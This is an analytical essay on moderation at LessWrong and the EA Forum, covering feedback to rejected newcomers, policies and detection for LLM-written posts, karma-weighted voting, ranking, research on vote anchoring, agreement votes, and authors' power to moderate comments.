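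The distinction between old and new users makes some sense, because someone who has written on a site for five years and has friends and a reputation there has more to lose than someone who joined yesterday. Habryka also argued that telling newcomers early that they are unlikely to fit in saves them from investing in something he will later take away. But newcomers are the least able to work out what they did wrong without help. If the forum wants a few of them to become good contributors, it gains more from explaining things to them than to regulars who already know the customs.

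Habryka replied that he had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual advice and found that it rarely improved their writing much, especially the second or third time. The exceptions, he said, were teenagers and people still learning English. Moderators also have limited time. In mid-2023, about 20 items came in each day, and spending ten minutes advising the author of each would have taken more than three hours.

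Research on Reddit suggests that much shorter explanations may be worth giving. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the decision fair and to say they would post again. For *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that when moderators explained a removal, the user's later posts were less likely to be removed. Explanations from software worked about as well as those from people.

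Moderators may have given explanations to the users who seemed most likely to learn, so the explanations may deserve only part of the credit. The findings don't really contradict Habryka, who was talking about repeated personal advice. Jhaver and colleagues studied short notices, most of which simply told people the rule. LessWrong's standard rejection reasons are notices of this kind, and they take a moderator a few seconds. The weaker part of LessWrong's system was probably its 2023 rate limits, which one moderator admitted the team was not communicating well.

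Even when moderators explain a rejection, the explanation can be hard to use. The newcomer whose messages to the Alignment Forum's team went unanswered had first submitted a proposal for measuring alignment to LessWrong. By their account, they were told it was too simple, so they added detail, and were then told it was too complicated. A moderator finally said that they had not read the proposal closely enough to judge it, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer concluded that LessWrong was an echo chamber. The moderator was probably right to reject the proposal, but the newcomer learned why only after complaining on the EA Forum, where a sympathetic reader found it too scattered to follow.

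Newcomers who repeat a familiar objection to AI risk get a clearer but demanding answer. In 2023 a moderator advised people with failed posts about AI to spend about 16 hours reading, then four hours working on one question they couldn't already answer, and then to write up the result. The moderator was happy to lose anyone with a confused view who wouldn't do this. Twenty hours is a lot for an economist or engineer who has noticed one possible mistake and would otherwise have spent an evening describing it, though it is very little for someone who hopes to do alignment research.

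LessWrong's draft answers for rejected authors invited them to write to the team, but warned that the moderators might not reply and could not have a long discussion. When the EA Forum adopted the automatic limits, one user asked that people with little karma have a quick way to appeal to a moderator, who would decide without presuming that the software had been right.

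## Rules on machine-written text

Moderators don't have time to check every argument in every submission, so they rely partly on the quality of the prose. A clear 2,000-word essay used to mean that someone had probably spent hours on it. A language model can now write an equally fluent essay with very few ideas in a minute, but a reader still needs about eight minutes to discover how little it contains.

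In spring 2025, LessWrong was getting four or five posts a day that its moderators thought a model had written. Habryka later put the number at about a dozen. He said that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes a day, whereas judging the ideas in each would have taken hours.

### The 2025 policy

The moderators published *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in March 2025. It allowed people to use a model as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. The writer Gwern had suggested a similar requirement in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, that people improve a model's text before posting it.

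As a rough guideline, authors were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. That comes to 40 minutes for a 2,000-word essay, about five times as long as it takes to read. They were also expected to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid typical AI assistant style. They could post raw AI output in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, or quote it in a post about AI.

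The policy also covered AI agents, programs that can act on a website by themselves, and its rules for them still apply. An agent may help write a post, but a person must put substantial work into the post and vouch for it. The moderators made one exception, for an agent that has little-known information and good reason to think this information would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

Moderators made no exceptions for disabilities or for people writing in a second language. One non-native speaker objected that the site required clear English but banned the tool that helped them write it. A moderator replied that such writers were no worse off than before language models, and that the team had no time to investigate who had a good reason to use them.

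The guideline was hard to enforce because moderators could see a post's style but not how long anyone had spent on it. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the team admitted that the rule about style had made the policy a de facto ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

### The 2026 replacement

Since March 2026, LessWrong has counted text as "LLM output" if a model wrote it, even if a person then revised it, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially revised it. Authors must put this text in a block that names the model. They don't have to label code, text that a model lightly edited, or their own account of facts and arguments they found with a model's help. Habryka drew the line for heavy editing somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

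The software rejects a post if a detector gives the text outside these blocks too high a score. This rule used to apply only to new users, but the moderators extended it to approved users and lowered the score that triggers a rejection.

According to the 2026 announcement, moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of labelled blocks. A note added to the older policy forbids first-time writers from using any AI text.

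Habryka wanted the blocks to be discreet so that authors wouldn't mind using them, and they differ from ordinary text mainly in their font. Several readers couldn't tell where a block ended. One almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule before realizing that the passage written by Anthropic's model Claude was in a block.

Some readers who noticed the blocks labeling machine-written text took them as a sign that they could skip the text, or even ignore the author. This gives authors a reason to leave the label off, so the policy depends heavily on the detector.

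### Posts as testimony

TsviBT (2025) made the main argument for the policy in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. People can't easily check most of what others tell them, such as personal experiences, expert opinions and how sure someone is. So they keep track of who has been right before, ask follow-up questions and trace claims to their source. If Bob and Carol each say that Alice is dishonest, it matters a great deal whether they both heard it from Eve. TsviBT argued that none of this works for a model's text, because nobody formed the beliefs in it or staked a reputation on them. Such text also tends to repeat existing claims, and the repetition can look like independent agreement.

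TsviBT disagreed with authors who thought their own case was different, arguing that an author who hasn't investigated something surprising in a model's text doesn't know enough to publish it, and that one who has investigated it could write something better. TsviBT also saw little reason to post text with nothing surprising in it.

The second step is the weak one, because some people who understand a subject well write badly. TsviBT would still rather read what these people write themselves, because a reader can often work out what a person was struggling to say. But if a newcomer follows this advice and their first post is unclear, LessWrong's moderators may reject it.

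The moderators adopted only part of the argument. They took no position on whether a model has beliefs of its own. They objected that the author had not chosen the words and, if asked to defend a confident sentence, might have to admit to being less sure. They also warned that models asked only to edit often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors tend to miss these changes.

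But people can testify in words they didn't choose. Witnesses sign statements that lawyers drafted, and one EA Forum user pointed out that busy senior researchers often talk a subject through and leave a junior colleague to write it up. This works if the named author reads the text carefully and corrects what is wrong. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether authors check a model's text this carefully. Habryka said he had been surprised by how badly people, including a number of high-karma users, judged whether they really stood behind such text. He has read a lot of these posts, but he is more likely to notice the careless ones, since a carefully corrected post may not look machine-written.

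Testimony also matters less when readers can check a claim themselves. Alignment posts contain many claims that readers can check, such as proofs and experiments with published code, and many that they have to take on trust, such as a researcher's account of why an approach felt unpromising.

Rules about whether a person or a model wrote the text also do little to catch mistakes in the research. LessWrong's moderators curated a post about solar storms whose author had used a model for some of the research. A reader who had shown the post to an expert then reported that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. The moderator defending the curation had said that people were worrying about major errors "for basically no good reason", but became unsure about the decision to curate the post after seeing the report.

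### Researchers who dictate

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's model Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. Under his reading of the new policy, he would have had to label four of his popular posts as machine-written. He said he would instead have broken the rule or published them on his own blog, perhaps with a link from LessWrong.

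The moderators told Nanda the posts were fine. All four had scored zero on their detector, and Habryka said he hadn't considered transcription when thinking about the policy. Nanda suggested exempting text "written or dictated by a human" if the model's editing was light, and the reply was that this seemed reasonable.

This settled the matter for Nanda, but only in a comment thread. The definition in the announcement still covers text that a model has substantially revised, so an author who reads only the announcement could easily conclude that dictation needs a label. Another user, who was two-thirds of the way through a long series written by a similar method, had the same worry. Habryka also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication if their authors stood behind every word, but this mainly helps people who know about the offer.

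### How often the detector is wrong

LessWrong uses a commercial detector called Pangram, especially on new users' first submissions. Some of these users insisted that they hadn't used AI. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, tested whether Pangram wrongly flags human writing, using 1,226 passages that 658 authors had posted on LessWrong before 2020. Ruby deliberately chose passages that seemed likely to fool it. Pangram flagged none of them, and none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022.

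If the first set had been a random sample, this result would make an error rate above about 1 in 400 unlikely. The rate could be higher for posts written today, because people now pick up phrases from chatbots. Pangram's makers may also have trained it on old LessWrong posts as examples of human writing.

Ruby also ran Pangram on samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established ones from each year:

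| | Flagged in 2024 | Flagged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 16% | 74% |
| Established users | 3% | 6% |

The increase among established users, from about two posts to about five, could easily be chance, but the increase among new users is far too large for that.

These figures suggest that mistakes matter more for established users. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 in 400 human-written posts. It would flag about 740 of 1,000 posts by new users, probably with no more than one mistake. It would flag about 60 of 1,000 posts by established users, and two or three of those could be mistakes. Extending automatic rejection to approved users therefore made any given rejection more likely to be wrong, though it also ended an obvious double standard.

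Ruby's figures are the best available measure of how much machine-written text LessWrong receives, but they are much weaker evidence of what the policies achieved. Newcomers clearly kept submitting such text after the 2025 policy, though they might have submitted even more without it. The figures also don't measure whether the posts that got through were any better.

Moderators can't learn how much machine-written text Pangram misses by testing it on old posts. They can't count the misses directly, because a well-disguised post looks like any other. They could estimate the number by asking volunteers to write posts with a model, disguise them as well as they can and run them through the detector. In 2025 one commenter predicted that detection would be very difficult or impossible within 12 to 24 months, and Habryka agreed that it was already getting harder.

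### Research by AI systems

One user worried that the 2026 policy would discourage people from automating alignment research. Someone might spend weeks guiding a coding agent to a good result, and the write-up would still carry the same label as unchecked text. The user wanted moderators to judge posts by their content and to use the detector only for labelling.

In early 2026, a moderator replied that models couldn't yet do alignment research on their own, and that when they could, AI companies would probably achieve this first. Claims about what models can't do become outdated quickly. The moderator's stronger reply was that LessWrong restricts model-written prose but lets people use models for research, so someone with a good result can describe it in their own words, which should take a few more hours after weeks of work.

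The extra hours would matter more if models produced good results faster than people could write them up, or produced results that nobody understood well enough to describe. Habryka himself guessed that within a year or two LessWrong would have to make a big change in how it dealt with AI. One user proposed letting models have their own accounts, which would gain or lose karma like everyone else's.

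### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum warns readers about machine-written posts and lets them decide. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) argued against a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also argued against relying on karma alone, because a post with almost no ideas can look good until someone has wasted time on it.

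Under the first version, from 7 May 2026, authors who had used a model to write a post had to disclose this at the top. Tremlett acknowledged that the rule was partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for final drafts. The rule lasted less than two months. Some people added notes when they had used a model only for research or not at all, while others posted low-effort output under a note claiming they had edited it substantially.

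On 3 July the moderators replaced these notes with automatic labels based on Pangram's score, which describe a post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. They set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can save a draft to see its label before publishing. This is fair to honest authors but lets others revise until the label disappears.

A detector's mistake harms an author less here than on LessWrong because the post still appears, but readers have more to sort through. One daily reader complained about 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly from new users, and wanted the moderators to delete the machine-written ones or at least show the label in the list of all posts. The moderators do move weak posts to the personal blog, and they expect nearly all fully machine-written posts to be weak.

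Users disagreed about what the forum would lose by being stricter. One said that going back and forth with a model produced contributions that otherwise wouldn't exist. Another was happy to give up some good contributions to keep a human voice, because they came to the forum partly to talk to people.

### Preprint servers

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a site where social scientists post papers before peer review, paused new submissions about AI for 90 days. It made exceptions for papers that journals had already accepted and for some empirical research on AI in society. Philip Cohen (2026) explained in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and allow time to write a policy. Moderators can apply such a rule quickly because they only need to know what a paper is about. LessWrong could hardly pause posts about AI, its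 main subject.

The policy that followed, *AI Policy* (2026), allows translation, copy-editing and dictation if authors disclose them, but forbids using generated text verbatim. Moderators may ask to see the original of a translated paper, and LessWrong could consider doing the same for people who write in a second language. The moderators rely on their own judgment because they don't want an arms race with people trying to fool a detector. Their warning signs include fanciful equations, grand theories with little evidence and papers divided into many short sections. They also reject superficial "proposed framework" papers whether or not a machine wrote them. This means they don't have to prove that an author used a model, but it probably also excludes some sincere outsiders who write that way unaided.

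The preprint server arXiv punishes carelessness instead. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked output from a model, such as references to papers that don't exist. Moderators can prove this without a detector, and the rule doesn't punish people who use AI carefully. It would help LessWrong less, because an essay with no references and no ideas may contain nothing a moderator could prove false.

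## How weighted votes work and what they reward

Moderators and detectors affect whether a post appears on LessWrong, but votes largely determine how many people read it. Some users' votes count for much more than others'.

### What a vote is worth

A normal vote is worth one or two points, and a strong vote is worth between 1 and 16. LessWrong publishes the karma a user needs for each weight, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same figures. These are most of them:

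| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Above a few hundred karma, a strong vote gains roughly one point each time the voter's karma doubles. The developers wanted roughly this curve but otherwise picked numbers that felt right. Very few people have the heaviest votes. Yudkowsky's strong vote was at one point worth 13 points. In the comments on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was shocked that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Another had already noted that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma. The strongest vote anyone there actually had was therefore worth 9 points.

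One strong vote from a high-karma user can outweigh the votes of several other people. Suppose five new users upvote a comment and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it. The upvotes add 5 points and the downvote removes 9, so the comment has a score of −4, not counting the author's own vote, even though five of the six voters upvoted it. If this is the author's first comment on LessWrong, their total karma is also negative. Under the published rate limits, they can then comment only once a day, and the software sends them back to the moderators for review.

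The outcome depends heavily on whether the experienced user casts a normal or a strong vote. A normal downvote would have removed only 2 points and left the comment at +3. The five newcomers could not have added weight by voting strongly, because a strong vote at 0 karma is worth the same as a normal one.

LessWrong doesn't ration strong votes, so it relies on users to hold back, and many seem to. One user whose strong vote was worth 10 points said that most comments have between 0 and 10, so adding 10 felt like far too much. Another had stopped casting strong votes because they thought it unethical to exaggerate their own voice, but expected to start again if enough other people were doing it. A third reviewed six weeks of their own votes and found that they had strong-voted at most 1–2% of comments. They added that they often used strong votes during community controversies but hadn't seen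 any in that period. If other users do the same, strong votes are rare overall but common in disputes.

Relying on users to limit their own strong votes also gives more influence to those who don't. A user with 100 karma who strong-votes everything moves each score by 3 points, while a user with 10,000 karma who casts only normal votes moves it by 2.

Authors vote for their own work by default. At first every comment started with its author's strong upvote, and one user complained that a typical comment's score therefore depended more on who had written it than on what anyone else thought. Since *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), comments have started with a normal upvote, but posts still start with a strong one, so a newcomer's post begins at 1 point and a post by someone with 10,000 karma begins at 9.

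### From karma to visibility

On the EA Forum, enough downvotes can push a post off the frontpage or collapse a comment so that readers have to click to see it. For the posts that stay up, LessWrong says it uses the same ranking formula as Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that site's version:

score = (points − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

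The penalties push down certain stories, such as controversial ones with more than 40 comments. Age has a larger exponent than points, so every story eventually sinks, however popular it is. A two-hour-old story with 11 points ranks the same as a six-hour-old story with about 49 or a day-old story with about 675. LessWrong's formula probably penalizes age less, since its average post gets only a few dozen points in total.

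Whatever the exact numbers, a formula like this gives early votes more influence than late ones. A strong vote in the first hour may keep a post visible long enough for others to vote on it, whereas the same vote three days later may do nothing. The author's own strong upvote always comes first, so posts by established authors, whose votes carry more weight, start with an advantage.

The LessWrong team has criticized the formula for a different reason. In April 2024, *Take the wheel Shoggoth* described it as the site's central way of allocating attention and complained that it shows almost nothing but recent posts, which encourages people to discuss whatever is newest. The team thought it very unlikely that the most important posts for a new user had all appeared in the past week or two, so it tried out a recommendation engine. Logged-in users later got a list that took half its posts from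 the old formula and half from the engine, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. This reduced the effect of karma on what regular users saw, but the engine chooses posts based on what each reader has viewed before, which may narrow their reading in another way.

Karma also depends on how many people can understand a post. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* argued that karma measures appeal to the forum's whole audience, so a post that only some readers can engage with will score lower unless the formula compensates. Suppose 1,000 people see a post about a quarrel in the community and 10% upvote it, giving it 100 upvotes. If only 100 of those people can understand a technical post and half of them upvote it, it gets 50. The technical post ranks lower, even though the people who understood it were five times as likely to upvote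 it. The EA Forum's separate Community section keeps the two kinds of post from competing directly, but it doesn't change how much karma their authors earn or how much weight that karma gives their votes.

Comparing karma across years is also misleading. According to a comment on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, each vote on the EA Forum was worth one point until the new site launched in late 2018 with heavier votes, and nobody seems to have re-weighted the old ones. Since then, the number of users has grown and regular users' votes have gained weight. A 2016 post with 13 points may have been liked by more people than a 2024 post with 40.

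### Whether experience should count for more

LessWrong's FAQ justifies weighted votes on the grounds that people who have earned the community's respect should have more influence than new sign-ups. Someone explaining the system to a user recalled that it was also meant to stop a surge of newcomers from swamping the site and its culture. One of LessWrong's developers argued that the top posts in a Reddit community often have little to do with its subject because they reached Reddit's main page and drew votes from people who had never visited the community before. Weighting gives such crowds less influence, which makes scores more stable.

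Under weighted voting, if 50 strangers with no karma arrive from a social media link and all upvote the same comment, six regulars with 10,000 karma each can outvote them by 54 points to 50. This protects the forum when its regulars have better judgment than the crowd, but it also lets them vote down a correction when the crowd consists of machine learning researchers who have noticed a mistake.

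EA Forum users debated the system in April 2025, in a poll on whether "vote power should scale with karma". More than 60 people marked their position on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Commenters ranged from 90% disagreement to 90% agreement, and several in between wanted to keep the weights but reduce or cap them. One user whose strong vote carried a lot of weight supported weighting but thought it should be less steep, partly because "the power goes to my head".

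One supporter said that weighted votes made moderation sustainable, and that they usually agreed when voters pushed a post's score below zero. Another compared the forum to a market, in which people with a good record gain influence. A critic replied that r/excel, a Reddit forum about spreadsheets, was about three times as active as the EA Forum and managed with volunteer moderators. A supporter answered that r/excel had probably never faced anything like the collapse of FTX, when large numbers of upset people arrived at once. This is a reasonable answer, but it is a stronger argument for weighted votes during a crisis than at other times.

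The market comparison is limited because a user can gain karma by writing many mediocre comments, as long as each gets a few points, whereas a trader who makes many bad bets loses money. Someone with 5,000 comments that earned 2 points each has the same voting power as someone with 100 posts that earned 100 points each. One critic in the poll thought the users with the most karma were mainly those who comment a lot in the forum's usual tone.

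The most common objection was that weighted votes would encourage groupthink. Users with popular views earn karma, which gives their votes more weight, and those votes then give more karma to others who share their views. One commenter imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people who vote only for their own side. The larger faction starts with twice as many upvotes. If vote weight were proportional to karma, its comments would soon have four times as much karma as the smaller faction's, then eight times, then sixteen.

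The commenter acknowledged that the real weights don't rise this fast, and the table shows how much difference this makes. If the larger faction's members each have 10,000 karma and the smaller faction's have 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points. If everyone in a faction strongly upvotes a comment, it gets 603 points from the larger faction or 264 from the smaller one. The ratio is about 2.3, compared with 2.0 if votes were equal, so the feedback between established factions is weak.

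Weighting matters much more when newer users disagree with older ones. Suppose 100 users with 100 karma each want to change the forum's prevailing view on something, and 40 users with 10,000 karma each don't. If everyone votes strongly, the newer users have 300 points and the older ones have 360. One supporter of weighting conceded that it could go wrong this way if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy, but didn't see it happening. Another supporter pointed out that the EA Forum's top users disagree with one another a lot. The account with the second-highest karma belonged to Habryka, a prominent critic of the organization that runs the forum.

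Critics also worried about incentives. A vote on the EA Forum affects a comment's visibility and its author's karma, which in turn affects how much the author's own votes count. One user said that after he argued against claims about race and intelligence, people downvoted his older writing and his votes lost weight. The forum forbids mass downvoting, as LessWrong has since it had trouble with the practice in 2014, but administrators look up who cast a vote only if they suspect abuse. They can't detect someone who upvotes friends a little too generously. The same user warned that any poll on the forum would be biased towards the existing system, because people who dislike it tend to leave.

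The most detailed proposal for reform described hiding bad contributions by vote as sometimes necessary, but compared it to a motion to end debate in a legislature, which usually needs a supermajority. Suppose three people cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people cast normal upvotes worth 2 points each. The comment ends up at −6 although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. Under the proposal, at most a third of the votes on each side would count as strong in determining whether to hide something, so the downvotes would count as 9, 2 and 2 and the comment would stay visible at +5. Hiding it would also require more downvoters than upvoters. The proposal would have kept the comment in the earlier example visible, and high-karma users would still have had more influence over the order of visible contributions.

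Much of the disagreement is about whether users with more karma are better judges, and the forums could test this with data they already have. They could compare the early votes of high-karma and low-karma users on posts from several years ago and see which group better predicted the posts that people still valued later. If the high-karma users did no better, the main remaining argument for weighting would be that it protects against sudden influxes of voters.

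### The influence of early votes

Experiments on other sites suggest that readers don't always judge comments independently of earlier votes. When they don't, weighted votes matter more, because a heavy early vote can influence later voters who would otherwise outnumber it.

In February 2012, a LessWrong user noticed that many of the highest-scoring posts had a first comment beginning with the word "upvoted", and wondered whether such comments were causing the votes. *LW anchoring experiment* describes Gwern's small test of this. After publishing a post, Gwern flipped a coin and used a second account under another name to leave either a comment such as "Upvoted; very interesting" or one such as "Downvoted; not very interesting", without voting. A few other regular authors joined in. Gwern recorded each post's karma about a month later.

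The eight posts with a favorable first comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a critical one averaged about 21. If the comments had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. But one post in the first group, by Scott Alexander, had 120 points. Without it, the group's average falls to 33 and the probability rises to about one in five. The results are consistent with a large effect or with none. Gwern had planned to continue for a year but stopped after about seven months, partly because keeping the second account disguised had become a chore that discouraged new posts.

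Readers downvoted the critical comments to about −6 on average but left the favorable ones near 0, although neither kind gave any real reasons. This was the clearest result, though Gwern hadn't set out to find it. Gwern concluded that LessWrong's users were hostile to careless criticism but not to careless praise. This bears on how the forum treats critics, but the sample was tiny and the comments deliberately said nothing useful.

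*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of an early vote on a far larger scale. According to MIT News, the researchers spent five months working with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit and randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if the researchers had left it alone, and its final score was 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but had no lasting effect on average because more people upvoted the comment to correct them.

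The random assignment makes this strong evidence that people were reacting to the score and not just to the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false votes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Comments on politics, business and culture showed the effect, but comments on economics and information technology didn't, and a discussion of alignment could resemble either group. Duncan Watts, who had earlier studied social influence, wondered whether users corrected the downvotes because the mood on that one site was unusually positive.

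In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got partly opposite results. They randomly gave an upvote, a downvote or nothing to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A downvote lowered a post's score by 5% and a comment's by 37%, so other users don't seem to have upvoted the downvoted comments enough to make up for it.

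One likely reason is that Reddit sorts comments by score, while the site in the earlier study sorted them only by time. A Reddit comment that is downvoted early drops down the page, so fewer people see it and can vote it back up. LessWrong also sorts comments by score, so the Reddit results probably apply to it better than the earlier ones do. But Glenski and Weninger took their comments from busy threads, where a comment can sink below hundreds of others, and most LessWrong threads are short enough to read to the end. Their averages also depend heavily on a few very high scores.

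Some LessWrong users vote according to roughly what score they think a comment deserves, upvoting it if it is below that score and leaving it alone or downvoting it if it is above. If most people did this, later votes would gradually cancel the effect of an undeserved early vote. None of the experiments tested what happens when the first vote is worth 9 points instead of 1. A larger first vote could persuade more people to follow it, or it could make the score look so out of place that more people correct it.

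### How authors respond to votes

Yudkowsky had hoped that downvotes would drive weak contributors away or teach them to do better. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) found neither effect in records of 42 million comments and 140 million votes from CNN, the political site Breitbart, a gaming site and a site about Korean entertainment.

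People whose comments are badly received may simply be worse writers, so the researchers compared similar people. They trained a statistical model to predict, from a comment's words alone, what share of its votes would be upvotes. They then looked for pairs of people with similar histories who had written equally good comments by this measure, one well received and the other badly received. They found 35,640 such pairs on CNN. They compared the next three comments each person wrote.

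Cheng and colleagues found that people wrote worse after their comments were badly received, and didn't write noticeably better after a good reception. How often they commented rose by about 30% after a bad reception and about 20% after a good one, and fell by about 15% among those who got no votes. People who had been voted down also downvoted others more in the following week. Those who received no feedback were the most likely to leave, so the researchers suggested that ignoring bad comments might work better than punishing them.

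The study's main weakness is its model of comment quality, whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual votes. If the model rated two comments as equal but missed that one was ruder, voters may have been reacting to a real difference, and the ruder author may have been getting angrier regardless of the votes. The researchers doubted that quarrels explained everything, because the changes carried over into other threads. The study also defined a bad reception broadly, as being in the bottom quarter of comments on each site, which on Breitbart could include a comment with 95% upvotes.

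On LessWrong, however, rate limits stop heavily downvoted users from responding by commenting 30% more. If Cheng and colleagues are right, downvotes alone may encourage the people they are supposed to discourage, which makes the limits more useful. But limiting how often people comment doesn't improve the quality of what they write.

Later research also found that a few downvotes rarely drive people away immediately. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) tracked the 2018 Reddit comments of 76,800 users of r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The chance that a user's next comment would be in the same community was between 91% and 98%, whatever scores their last three comments there had received. Even people whose first comment in a community got a negative score usually kept commenting there. But the study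 looked at consecutive comments within a single session, so it would rarely capture people who finished an argument and never came back. It also found signs that downvotes might have some effect in the longer term.

Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of upvotes experimentally in *Good Question!*. They gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those given an upvote asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others. They were also more likely to answer somebody else's question (18.4% compared with 16.3%), and this effect was still present after twelve weeks. First-time posters responded no differently from experienced ones.

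A second upvote added nothing. If people on LessWrong react similarly, one point from a stranger may encourage a newcomer about as much as nine points from a veteran. Wachs and colleagues also found that much of the increase in answering came from visibility. An upvoted question was more likely to get an answer, and people who had received help were more likely to give it. But a heavy vote could do more than a light one to get a newcomer's post seen by someone who will reply.

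### Agreement votes

With a single vote, readers have to judge both whether a comment is worth reading and whether it is right. A reader who finds an objection thoughtful but mistaken has to choose which judgment to vote on, and the author can't tell which they chose. If enough readers downvote comments they think are mistaken, good arguments for unpopular views are hidden.

LessWrong began testing separate agreement votes on selected threads in 2021. In January 2022 it also tried a system that let readers rate comments for truth, aim, clarity and "seeking" and add emoji. One user commenting in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) was "closest to 'hate it'", because it made voting and reading take longer without adding much. LessWrong chose the simpler agreement votes and introduced them on all new comment threads on 24 June 2022, according to the links in that thread.

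At the launch, one user joked that they had little reason to stop downvoting things they disagreed with, since an ordinary downvote still had consequences and a disagreement vote had none. Another user saw nothing wrong with mixing the two kinds of vote, because they would rather recommend true comments. This makes sense when readers just want the answer to a factual question, but less sense when the discussion is meant to find out whether the majority is mistaken.

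The strongest objection came from a prolific contributor who had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true. This user thought a vote on agreement mostly showed people whether they were like everyone else. Ordinary downvotes didn't put this user off, but a visible agreement score of −9 made them want to leave the site. Other users liked seeing that readers valued a comment despite disagreeing with it. Agreement votes may therefore encourage some dissenters and drive away others, but nobody has counted either group.

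Agreement scores were also hard to interpret because strong agreement votes had the same weights as other strong votes. A single vote took one comment's agreement score to −10. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, avoided the problem by showing how many people agreed and how many disagreed. *Forum feature update* describes how the EA Forum later merged agreement voting with a set of reaction icons and removed strong agreement votes. This brought its totals closer to a count of people.

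An EA Forum user plotted karma against agreement for comments from 2022, the first year of agreement voting there, and found that the two were strongly related. One might expect them to be largely unrelated if agreement votes had worked perfectly, but at the launch one LessWrong user predicted that they would go together in most cases and offered to bet on it. The EA Forum comments with the highest agreement scores were mostly from controversial threads, and another user noticed that all of them defended effective altruism's leaders, or something they had done, against questions or criticism.

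People who commented on the plot suggested three explanations for why karma and agreement rose together. Voters may still have been giving karma to whatever they agreed with, in which case the new vote had failed to separate the two judgments. Or they may have been judging well, since a good argument tends to persuade people and a true comment is usually more useful than a false one. The third explanation is that comments with more readers get more of both kinds of vote. Suppose 100 people read one comment and 1,000 read another, and in each case 5% upvote it and a different 5% mark that they agree. The first comment gets 5 upvotes and 5 agreement votes, and the second gets 50 of each, so karma and agreement rise together even though no reader cast both kinds of vote on the same comment.

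The EA Forum could rule out most of the third explanation by comparing the share of voters who upvoted a comment with the share who agreed with it, instead of the totals. To tell the other two apart, it would have to look at how individuals vote. If people who disagree with a well-argued comment upvote it nearly as often as people who agree with it, they are probably judging the argument. If they hardly ever upvote it, they are probably still voting for their own side.

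## Harsh criticism, authors' control over comments, and bans

Voters can push a harsh comment down the page, but the post's author still has to decide whether to answer it. Since 2018, LessWrong has also let many authors delete such comments or ban the critic from their posts.

### What authors can do

The team introduced author moderation in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). Authors needed 100 karma (later lowered to 50) to moderate comments on their personal blog posts and 2,000 to moderate comments on their frontpage posts. They can delete a comment, delete a whole thread without a trace, or ban a user from one or all of their own posts. The software sends deleted comments back to the people who wrote them.

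Authors must first choose one of three labels, so that commenters know what to expect. "Easy Going" authors delete only spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors apply particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors delete whatever they find annoying or counterproductive.

The team hesitated to give authors control over comments on the frontpage because it was supposed to reflect the whole community. But if authors lost that control whenever a moderator moved their post there, the move would feel like a punishment. The threshold of 2,000 was a compromise. One commenter thought it suspiciously convenient that this number let Yudkowsky moderate his frontpage posts and excluded most other authors. Habryka replied that he had wanted authors to control their personal blogs before he discussed it with Yudkowsky. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only happy to republish his writing on LessWrong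 if he could delete comments, and that this had been a big consideration.

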